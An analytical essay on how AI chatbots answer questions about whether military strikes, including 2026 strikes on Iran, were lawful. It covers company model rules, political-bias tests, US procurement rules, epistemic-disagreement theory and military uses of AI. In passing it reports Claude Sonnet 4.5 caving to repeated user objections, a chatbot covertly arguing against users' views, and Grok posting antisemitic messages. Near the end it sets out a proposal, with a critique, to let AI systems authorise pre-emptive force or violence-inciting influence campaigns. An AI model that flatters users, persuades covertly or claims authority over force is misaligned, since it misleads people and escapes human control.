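Anthropic trains Claude towards these aims by rewarding answers that fit written character traits, some of which it has used since early 2024. One trait is avoiding strong partisan stances on issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree". Another is trying to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This works reasonably well for questions about taxes. On a war, a model that reports the law accurately may seem to support one country because the law favours that country, and softening the answer to avoid this would make it less accurate. Anthropic describes the traits as experimental and keeps revising them.

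Anthropic also puts the six aims in Claude's system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation on Claude.ai. Businesses that use Claude through its programming interface don't have to adopt these aims and can configure Claude to express their own values within Anthropic's usage policy. The AI Roundtable gives its models no such instructions, so Claude's "Maybe" about Iran is weak evidence of what Claude would have told a user of Anthropic's own app.

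Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as an appeal to character and virtue, and thinks the 2026 revision widened the contrast. For a disputed strike, the two approaches lead to similar behavior. Both companies want their models to engage with the question without partisanship and attend to the evidence, and both leave the model to judge how disputed the question is.

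### xAI and Google

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. In the version for Grok 4, released that July, it told the model to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved current events or subjective claims. It also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company removed a similar line from the instructions for Grok's account on X that month, after the account posted antisemitic messages. A developer can change a system prompt in minutes, so an answer about a war that Grok gave on Monday may reflect instructions that no longer applied on Tuesday.

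Grok 4's prompt also had a rule relevant to polls about war, which let the model ignore restrictions in a subjective political question that forced a certain format or a partisan reply. A demand for a one-word answer on whether a strike was legal is arguably such a restriction, and ignoring it would let the model include what one word leaves out.

Google's public overview of its Gemini app describes a default close to OpenAI's. On contentious topics, Gemini is meant to give a balanced account of several viewpoints unless the user asks for a particular one. Balance alone is less helpful than OpenAI's rule about proportion, because a balanced account can still give poorly supported views the same weight as well-supported ones.

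### "Does international law allow anticipatory self-defence?"

Both OpenAI and Anthropic would want a model to give a substantive answer to this question. Part of that answer is plain fact, such as the wording of Article 51 and the absence of any International Court of Justice ruling on imminent attacks. Neither company's rules give a model reason to hedge about those points.

The rest is a dispute among informed people over an ambiguous text. For such questions, Anthropic recommends reticence and OpenAI recommends describing the significant views. An answer that satisfies both might read: "Many states and scholars accept force against an attack that is about to happen. Others, including the Non-Aligned Movement, read the Charter as requiring an attack that has begun, and the International Court has not settled the point. Far fewer accept force against a danger that is still distant."

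The model still has to decide what "in proportion to the evidence" means for a legal rule. In medicine, a view supported by ten good trials deserves more space than one supported by an anecdote. Restrictivists and expansionists disagree about what counts as evidence for a legal rule, so the model cannot weigh their positions without partly adopting one side's standard.

### "Were the February 2026 strikes on Iran lawful?"

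The subject is more heated, but most international lawyers who have written about the strikes call them unlawful. Both companies' rules support an answer that reports this majority view alongside the arguments of the minority and the State Department, without suggesting an even split. They also support neutral wording. "Aggression" is a poor choice for the model's own description because, as a legal term, it implies that the strikes were unlawful.

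It is much less clear whether the model should also say, "The strikes were unlawful." A model that sorts questions by topic will withhold its view because the war divides American politics, while one that sorts them by evidence may say plainly that the large majority of specialists is right. Neither company specifies whether a question counts as contested because the public disagrees about it, because governments do, or because experts do.

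These rules also don't specify how much disagreement makes a question contested. Their examples are usually at the extremes, such as the shape of the earth, on which everyone informed agrees, and abortion, on which people's values plainly divide them. The Iran strikes lie in between, since a small minority with relevant expertise defends them. A model could rarely state a legal conclusion if one informed dissenter were enough to make a question contested. But if a bare majority settled the question, the model might have to change its verdict when a few professors changed their minds.

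Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 Model Spec have answers that several principles support at once, so neither the model nor a reader can learn from them what OpenAI wants in a difficult case. On the legality of force, people would learn more about OpenAI's intentions from an example about a disputed air strike, with one good answer and one bad one, than from another paragraph on objectivity.

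A model can also separate the factual claims from the legal argument. It can state as fact that the State Department's legal case does not rely on an imminent attack and that the public evidence does not show one, because even a reader who supports the war can check both claims against the document and the evidence. The claim that an earlier armed conflict made the strikes lawful is a legal argument, so the model can report who accepts it and why most lawyers don't.

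### How Anthropic and OpenAI test for political bias

Anthropic has reported on political bias in each of its models since February 2025, and on 13 November 2025 it released an automated version of its test. The test uses pairs of requests on the same subject from opposite political positions, such as one for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, and the tasks include writing persuasive essays and jokes and answering questions about evidence and the model's own opinion.

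Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The first was *even-handedness*, meaning that the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The other two were how often a model acknowledged opposing perspectives, for instance with a caveat or counterargument, and how often it refused.

| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing perspectives | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
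| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89 percent. Anthropic considers the top four too close to separate. The comparison between Claude and GPT-5 is doubtful, because Claude had a system prompt instructing it to be even-handed and GPT-5 had none. Gemini also had none, but it got the highest score.

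Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, which invites suspicion of bias, so it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. That makes it unlikely that Claude simply favoured itself, but the two models may share a blind spot and give the same wrong grades.

In a 2026 update on election safeguards before the American midterms, Anthropic wrote that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. It traced this principle to Claude's constitution.

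OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025, describes the company's test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has prompts that lean left, right or neither way, and some use emotionally charged language. An AI grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, escalating the user's political language, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason.

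OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. The models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but did worse on charged ones, and worst on strongly liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. But most people use ChatGPT for homework, code and recipes, so that figure is weak evidence of how often replies to political questions are biased.

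### Does a test of American politics cover international law?

Anthropic says its test focused on current American politics and did not assess international contexts. OpenAI also began with American English, though it reported early signs that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere. Those signs suggest that its five categories of bias may be useful beyond American English, but they do not show whether ChatGPT describes Article 51 correctly.

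Both tests would still detect some faults in answers about war. If a model wrote a full legal brief for Israel and three bullet points for Iran, a grader using Anthropic's method should mark it down. Someone could easily build a new pair of prompts from "Argue that the 2026 strikes were lawful" and "Argue that the 2026 strikes were unlawful".

However, a high score on that pair would not show that the model answers the direct question well. The model might write two excellent briefs and then falsely tell the next user that lawyers are evenly divided. The measure could even discourage accuracy, because the grader looks for evidence of similar strength on both sides. If one side has weaker evidence, honest briefs will be unequal, and a model can make them look equal only by inflating the weak one or holding back on the strong one.

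Under OpenAI's categories, "The strikes were unlawful" could count either as a political opinion that the model expresses as its own or as a legal conclusion that the evidence supports. A grader who considers it a political opinion will mark it as bias, however good the reasoning is. If OpenAI trains its models to score well with such a grader, they may learn to avoid legal verdicts altogether, even if nobody at the company decided that they should.

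The domestic tests also divide people into left and right. Opinions on a war often divide by country instead, so an American conservative and an American liberal may both accept an account that most Iranians or most Brazilians would reject. Swapping the countries, as Poli-Bias does, suits wars better, but it does not measure knowledge of the law. To test whether a model reports legal disagreement accurately, a tester needs a regularly updated list of the main positions and a fair estimate of how many specialists hold each.

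### What the US government requires of the models it buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not distort its answers to fit an ideology, the order's main example being diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

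In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, told agencies how to put the principles into contracts. A supplier that breaks them and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. Suppliers can show openness by disclosing system prompts, specifications and test results, so documents like the Model Spec and Anthropic's bias scores now also have a commercial use.

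Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's November test to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing fits, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to publicise its neutrality. But the administration's order cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had already been training Claude on traits of this kind since early 2024 and reporting on bias since February 2025. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* notes that the order applies only to government agencies, but that companies' responses to it will probably change the products they sell to everyone.

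These rules become awkward when the buyer is on one side of the dispute. The United States attacked Iran in 2026 and says it acted lawfully. Suppose a State Department official asks a model whether the attack was lawful. The model replies that most international lawyers who have published on the question think it was unlawful, and sets out both their argument and the department's. On any ordinary reading, this answer meets both principles, because it is true and favours no party or ideology. The order does not require a model's answers to match the government's view of the law.

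Yet the agency that bought the model also judges whether it complies, and the order does not define "partisan", so an official who dislikes an answer could call it political bias. Even if no official ever does, a company with a large contract at stake may decide that the safest model is one that calls every American use of force "contested". By contrast, the Anthropic constitution says, at least on paper, that Claude's confidence should follow the evidence even when that conflicts with an official body's position.

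A government also has a practical interest in hearing that its use of force may be illegal. In 2003, British ministers were poorly served by a document that left out their own lawyer's doubts. OpenAI's rules allow a model to write a one-sided defence of the strikes if a State Department lawyer explicitly asks for one. But if the same lawyer asks how a court would probably rule, a one-sided reply would be useless.

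Outsiders could check for pressure by asking the government's version of a model and the public version the same questions, then repeating them with the countries swapped. If only the government's version gave more lenient verdicts, and only on American strikes, the law would not explain the difference. The check would be hardest to run where it matters most, because the order lets agencies make exceptions for national security systems, which the people who plan air strikes are likely to use.

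## The arguments for and against giving a verdict

OpenAI and Anthropic leave it unclear whether a model should ever say "The strikes were unlawful" in its own voice. People who want verdicts from models and people who don't can agree that a good answer gives the rule, the facts, the reasons, and how many lawyers take each side. They disagree about whether the model should also give its own verdict.

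### What a verdict would add

A user who asks "Was this strike legal?" wants a verdict, and a model that works out a likely answer but withholds it is less helpful than it could be. One reply is that an adult who knows the arguments and the balance of opinion can reach her own conclusion. An international lawyer can, but most readers have never had to combine a disputed rule with doubtful facts. They could easily take "lawyers disagree about the rule" to mean "it could go either way", which is often badly wrong.

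Silence can also favour the stronger party. A powerful government can nearly always find lawyers to write an arguable case for a strike, and if it is a permanent member of the Security Council, it can veto any condemnation there. If models call every arguable case "contested", the government gains from having made an argument, however poor. But the stronger country isn't always in the wrong, and a model that gave verdicts to help weak countries would not be even-handed. Verdicts might even help strong countries, since every model Suttle and Lillis tested tended to side with the better advocate. The concern about favouring the stronger party is a good argument against refusals and vague answers, but a much weaker one against a reply saying that most lawyers consider the strike illegal, since that reply does little to help the government.

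A model can also avoid false balance without giving a verdict by accurately reporting what share of lawyers hold each view. But this may not be enough when a minority view depends on a plain mistake. Suppose one lawyer in ten defends Norland's raid on Sudria, and only because she wrongly believes that the International Court of Justice has approved anticipatory self-defence. A model that reports only the nine-to-one split omits the most useful information it could give the user. If it does point out the mistake, adding that the raid was probably unlawful goes only slightly further.

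A reasoned conclusion also gives other people something to check, which "this is a complex issue" does not. Goldsmith's eight-step answer to Parliament is an example. However, the reasons a model states may not be the ones that produced its answer, as ChatGPT's unsupported rule on armed groups suggested. Few users check anything, so the benefit comes mainly from the lawyers, journalists and researchers who do.

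### How a disputed rule can go with a confident answer

Suppose that Norland claims anticipatory self-defence, and a careful lawyer puts numbers on her doubts. (The numbers are invented.) She thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the law allows force against an imminent attack. If it does, she puts the chance that Sudria's attack was imminent at 0.2. If both are true, she puts the chance that the raid was necessary and proportionate at 0.6. The last estimate assumes the earlier ones because they are connected: if an attack really was hours away, talks were less likely to stop it. The raid is lawful by this route only if all three conditions hold, so she multiplies:

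0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.084

A lawyer can tell a client that this defence of the raid probably fails, at odds of about eleven to one, even though she has real doubts about the rule and knows that her colleagues disagree about it. Their disagreement hardly matters here, because the defence probably fails even if the expansionists are right.

| What the lawyer believes | Law allows anticipation | Attack was imminent | Force was necessary and proportionate | Chance the raid was lawful by this route |
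|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her first estimates | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8.4% |
| The law certainly allows anticipation | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12% |
| The rule is a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 6% |
| New intelligence points to an imminent attack | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 37.8% |
| New intelligence, and the law certainly allows anticipation | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 54% |

With imminence at 0.9, she still thinks this defence will probably fail, but she can no longer be confident. The dispute about the rule now matters too, because settling it in Norland's favour would raise the defence's chance of success above one half. A model that reports only how lawyers divide over the rule would give the same answer in both situations, although the client's position is very different.

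The starting probability of 0.2 depends partly on what "imminence" means in law. Suppose the lawyer thinks there is a 75 percent chance that it means nearness in time and a 25 percent chance that the last-chance test is correct. She thinks the attack has a 5 percent chance of meeting the first test and a 65 percent chance of meeting the second. Her overall probability is then 0.2 (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.65). A colleague who has read the same intelligence but is sure the last-chance test is correct would start from 0.65.

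Even if this defence fails, there might be a 10 percent chance that the raid was lawful on some other ground, such as an earlier attack by Sudria that was still under way. That raises the total chance that the raid was lawful to about 18 percent. A lawyer who leaves this out has estimated only whether one defence succeeds, when the client asked whether the raid was lawful. She should also round her result, because 0.084 looks far more exact than the guesses behind it.

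### When equally good judges disagree

The lawyer's own estimate is 0.7, and she has to decide how far to move it when an equally able colleague says 0.1. Philosophers call such a colleague an *epistemic peer*, someone you consider as likely as you are to be right about the question.

On *conciliatory* views, two equally capable people who disagree should move towards each other's opinion. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) introduces the idea with a case from the American philosopher David Christensen, in which five friends split a restaurant bill. Two of them, equally good at arithmetic, work out each person's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. It would be odd for either to insist on her own figure just because it is hers.

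Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the "equal weight view", on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. He argues that it would be absurd to always favour your own answer, because you could then go through your disagreements with a friend, decide that she had made most of the mistakes, and conclude that you were the better judge without checking any of the answers.

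On *steadfast* views, you may sometimes keep your opinion when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly, another American philosopher, objects that the equal weight view ignores how well each person has reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a 10 percent chance that a raid was lawful. One lawyer reads it correctly and says 10 percent, while her colleague misreads it and says 70. If both move to the midpoint of 40 percent, she gives up a correct answer because her colleague made an error. In his later work, Kelly treats peers' opinions as further evidence, which a person should add to the evidence she started with.

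Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Able philosophers reject it, so its supporters seem obliged to become less sure of it.

Elga's view also seems to require people to suspend judgement on almost every interesting question, but Elga denies this in *Reflection and disagreement* (2007). He argues that opponents in a tangled political dispute usually disagree about so many connected matters that they don't regard one another as peers. That describes restrictivists and expansionists quite well, since they also disagree about how to read treaties, what proves a custom and whether wars do any good. Each camp could therefore keep its position. A model could dismiss one camp for not being its peer only if it had already sided with the other on those wider questions.

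Neither theory requires a model to withhold a verdict. If nine in ten peers call a raid unlawful, a model that gives each of them equal weight should lean towards "unlawful", and it should suspend judgement only when peers are fairly evenly split. A steadfast model could side with the minority, but only if it had assessed the arguments well. There is little reason to trust the assessment of a model that reverses its answers when a user objects.

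It is also hard to define "equal weight" in numbers, and Jehle and Fitelson show that several obvious formulas fail. One difficulty arises when a conclusion depends on several questions. Suppose one lawyer gives the rule a 90 percent chance and imminence 10 percent, while another gives the rule 10 percent and imminence 90 percent. Leaving necessity aside, each concludes that the raid has a 9 percent chance of being lawful. But if a model averages their answers to each question, it gets 50 percent for both and a 25 percent chance that the raid was lawful, which is far higher than either lawyer believes. To report expert opinion on a strike, a model should therefore use each lawyer's conclusion about the strike as a whole, rather than combine polls on the separate issues.

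An AI system also should not count every opinion as separate evidence, because lawyers learn from one another. Suppose you think a raid is equally likely to have been lawful or unlawful, and a lawyer who is right three times in four says it was unlawful. The odds that she is right are 3 to 1. If a second lawyer, just as reliable, studies the case independently and agrees, the odds rise to 9 to 1. If the second lawyer just took the first one's word, the odds stay at 3 to 1, because the second would have agreed even if the first had been wrong.

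Because an AI model learned the law largely from what lawyers wrote, adding its opinion on whether a use of force was legal to theirs counts the lawyers' views twice.

### Does a hard case have a right answer?

Estimating the chance that a strike was lawful makes sense only if the law has an answer. H. L. A. Hart, the British philosopher from whom Selvadurai took the word "penumbra", thought that it sometimes has none. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it may not settle whether a child can bring roller skates, because the people who wrote it never thought about skates. In Hart's view, a judge who gets such a case has to use her discretion, choosing for reasons of policy or fairness, and her choice makes new law.

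On Hart's view, the phrase "if an armed attack occurs" clearly covers tanks crossing a border but may not settle the case of fuelled but unfired missiles. In a national legal system, a court or legislature can fill such a gap. Hart noted that international law has no legislature and no courts with compulsory jurisdiction, so a gap can remain for decades. If a model gives the verdict "unlawful" in such a case, it makes a choice that nobody has authorised it to make and presents that choice as a finding about existing law.

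Ronald Dworkin, an American philosopher, thought that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer. One of his examples was an 1889 New York case about whether a young man who had poisoned his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. No statute stopped him, but the judges refused to let him inherit because no one should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that they had applied a principle that was already part of the law rather than invented a rule. He thought a judge in a hard case should look for the interpretation that best fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light. In his view, a right answer can exist even if the judge cannot prove that she has found it.

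On Hart's theory, a verdict in a hard case looks unauthorised. A model that follows Dworkin can give one, but the verdict is partly a moral opinion because it relies on a view about what the ban on force is for. The model must decide, for instance, whether the Charter's main purpose is to stop wars from starting or to protect states from destruction. Developers usually want their models to avoid taking sides on such disputed questions of value.

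In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice came close to declaring that the law had no answer. Judge Rosalyn Higgins, dissenting, objected that making such a declaration was not part of the Court's practice. A follower of Dworkin could say that the judges had failed to find an answer that existed, while a follower of Hart could say that they had been honest about a gap in the law.

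The dispute also affects what the lawyer's 0.7 means. For Dworkin, it can be the probability that the best interpretation of the law allows anticipatory self-defence. If Hart is right and the law doesn't settle the question, it can only be a forecast of how a court would choose. British government lawyers make the same kind of forecast when they use their scale of legal risk.

Hart's objection applies only where the choice between readings of Article 51 decides whether a strike was legal. If a disputed raid fails on every reading that lawyers seriously defend, it is unlawful whichever reading is best, and even if none is.

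### No authority and no secret files

A model's verdict binds nobody, but neither does a professor's, and readers rarely object to professors giving opinions. However, a professor signs her article, and colleagues can cite it against her for the rest of her career, while a developer can change a model's answer overnight. These are good reasons for a model to call its verdict an assessment and to mention that no court has ruled. They are weaker reasons to withhold the verdict, because a developer can change a model's undated report of disagreement just as quickly.

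AI systems' lack of access to secret information is a more serious objection. Norland may have intercepted an order that it cannot publish without revealing how it listens to Sudria's army. Outside lawyers also write articles without seeing the order, but some of those articles are wrong as a result.

Secret evidence matters more for some strikes than for others. A model can test how much it matters by assuming that it shows everything the attacking government claims. If the strike would still be unlawful, a verdict is fairly safe, because governments have good reason to describe their best evidence at least in outline. If the strike would then be lawful, the model doesn't know enough to call it unlawful without qualification. In the worked example, evidence that raised the chance of imminence from 0.2 to 0.9 would more than quadruple the chance that the raid was lawful.

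Despite the uncertainty, a government must still justify its use of force. But a model that knows only the public evidence is often justified in concluding only that Norland has not shown its raid was lawful, not that the raid was unlawful.

### One answer and millions of readers

A widely used model that misstates the law can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. A newspaper columnist who makes a mistake misleads her own readers, and other columnists may correct her or make different mistakes. If officials and scholars repeat the model's error, it may affect the law itself. How serious this objection is depends partly on how much models change people's minds.

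AI systems can be very persuasive when someone instructs them to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, since revised) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, and rated it again. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In another experiment, a model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

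The models' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They wrote about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as debaters who had by then had extra coaching. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Five to ten months later, however, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

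People in that study had agreed to talk about politics with a partner who was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of a chatbot they had built. Whenever universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) came up naturally during the eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view of it. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

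The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. The single open conversation shifted support by 21 points. Covert persuasion had little effect partly because the subject seldom came up, and 40 percent of the people assigned to it never encountered the argument. But those who did still moved far less than people in the open conversation. Users of the covert version were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

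A verdict on a strike doesn't exactly match either condition. The user has asked for the answer and so will see it, but the model has not been instructed to persuade her. Few users ask, and the war in Iran came up in about 0.7 percent of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform. One short verdict probably has an effect well below 21 points, but this is a guess, because neither team compared a verdict with a report of disagreement.

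Leaving out the verdict may also reduce a model's influence less than people expect. If persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims, a reply with twenty points against a strike and three in its favour will sway readers whether or not it ends with "unlawful". Readers can at least see a verdict and argue with it. Velez and colleagues note that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by auditing a chatbot's replies, and an open verdict is even easier to audit. The risk of influencing millions of people is therefore a stronger reason to get the whole answer right, including the selection of arguments, than to omit the verdict.

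Hackenburg and colleagues worry that if both sides in a dispute use the same persuasive models, the companies that build them could influence the outcome by choosing which positions the models will argue for. A company that lets its model condemn some countries' wars but call other countries' wars "contested" would have this kind of influence even if the model's answers weren't meant to persuade anyone.

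### When the user can order a strike

A wrong answer can do more harm when a minister relies on it than when a newspaper reader does, because the minister may start a war or leave her country open to an attack that she could lawfully have stopped. Armed forces already use chatbots. According to a research project at the University of Amsterdam, the US military requires its officers to use a system called GenAI.mil, and the Dutch have built one called DefGPT. Commanders could ask such systems for their state's legal position or for an assessment of a planned operation, according to the project.

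The case for a verdict looks stronger here, because a commander has to act and can give the model intelligence that the public never sees. But she also chooses which intelligence to give it, and if she wants a verdict of "lawful", she can leave out a report that talks are going well. She can also keep objecting until the model gives in, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did in Suttle and Lillis's tests.

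In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (*International Law Studies*, 2026), Roscini sees benefits in using AI to inform decisions about self-defence. A system could run war games to find peaceful alternatives that officials had missed, estimate whether an attacker is likely to strike again, and forecast how much a response would harm civilians and the environment. It could also work fast enough to be useful during a cyberattack. Since a state must judge necessity on the information reasonably available to it, Roscini suggests that better tools could raise the standard of care the law expects.

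He nevertheless urges caution, mainly because he doubts that anyone can turn "reasonable" and "excessive" into computer code. This objection applies more to systems that follow fixed rules than to language models, which can discuss what is reasonable in ordinary words, if not always correctly. He also points out that few armed attacks have occurred since 1945, and that they differ so much that one may be a poor guide to the next. This objection is harder to answer, because a more capable model would still have the same few cases to learn from. An enemy could also feed a system false data, or disguise the origin of a cyberattack so that an innocent country appears responsible.

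Roscini also doubts that removing emotion always improves a decision. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American depth charges were exploding around a Soviet submarine whose commander wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Another officer refused to agree because he was not convinced that war had begun. Roscini wonders whether an AI system would have advised the same restraint.

Keeping a human in charge is not a complete safeguard. Officials who are short of time may defer to recommendations they cannot examine, until they become what one account calls "a rubber stamp". Roscini therefore thinks a system that reports a 90 percent likelihood of attack would at least have to give the grounds for that estimate.

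In 2022, Grimal and Pollard made a much bolder proposal in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*: the law should let advanced AI systems authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not yet imminent. Under their three-phase test, the system first verifies that a serious attack is coming, perhaps years in advance. It then decides whether action is a last resort, on the theory that it has already calculated every move and countermove, as a chess program might. Finally, it checks that the target is lawful and weighs the harm to civilians, including whether anyone could repair the damage.

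They mainly have propaganda in mind. In their example, the island state of Europa suffers cyberattacks while its rival Hegemone gathers troops nearby. They conclude that existing law probably would not allow Europa to strike. But if Europa's AI system calculated that an attack was inevitable unless Europa acted, they would let the system run an influence campaign, even one that foreseeably led other people to use violence against Hegemone. They also ask whether the system might order direct force, but leave the question open.

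Grimal and Pollard concede that present systems fall well short of what their test requires. But they argue that debate about the future should not depend on the failures of old machines, such as the Soviet warning system that falsely reported five American missiles in the 1980s. They also expect people to come to rely on AI predictions without knowing how the system reached them. Roscini wants to prevent this kind of reliance.

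Roscini replies that they mistake a high probability for certainty. Chess has two players and fixed rules, whereas a real crisis has countless variables. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of 1,000 tense stand-offs lead to an attack, and that a system correctly predicts 9 of those 10 but gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the other 990. It would raise about 58 alarms, of which about 49 would be false. If a government struck on every alarm, roughly five out of six strikes would hit a country that was not going to attack it.

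Even a perfect forecast would not make the strike necessary. Roscini points out that the state would still have to show that only force could avert the attack, which becomes harder the further off the attack is. If a model told Norland's leaders in 2026 that Sudria would invade in 2029, they would have three years to negotiate, find allies, strengthen their defences and take their evidence to the Security Council.
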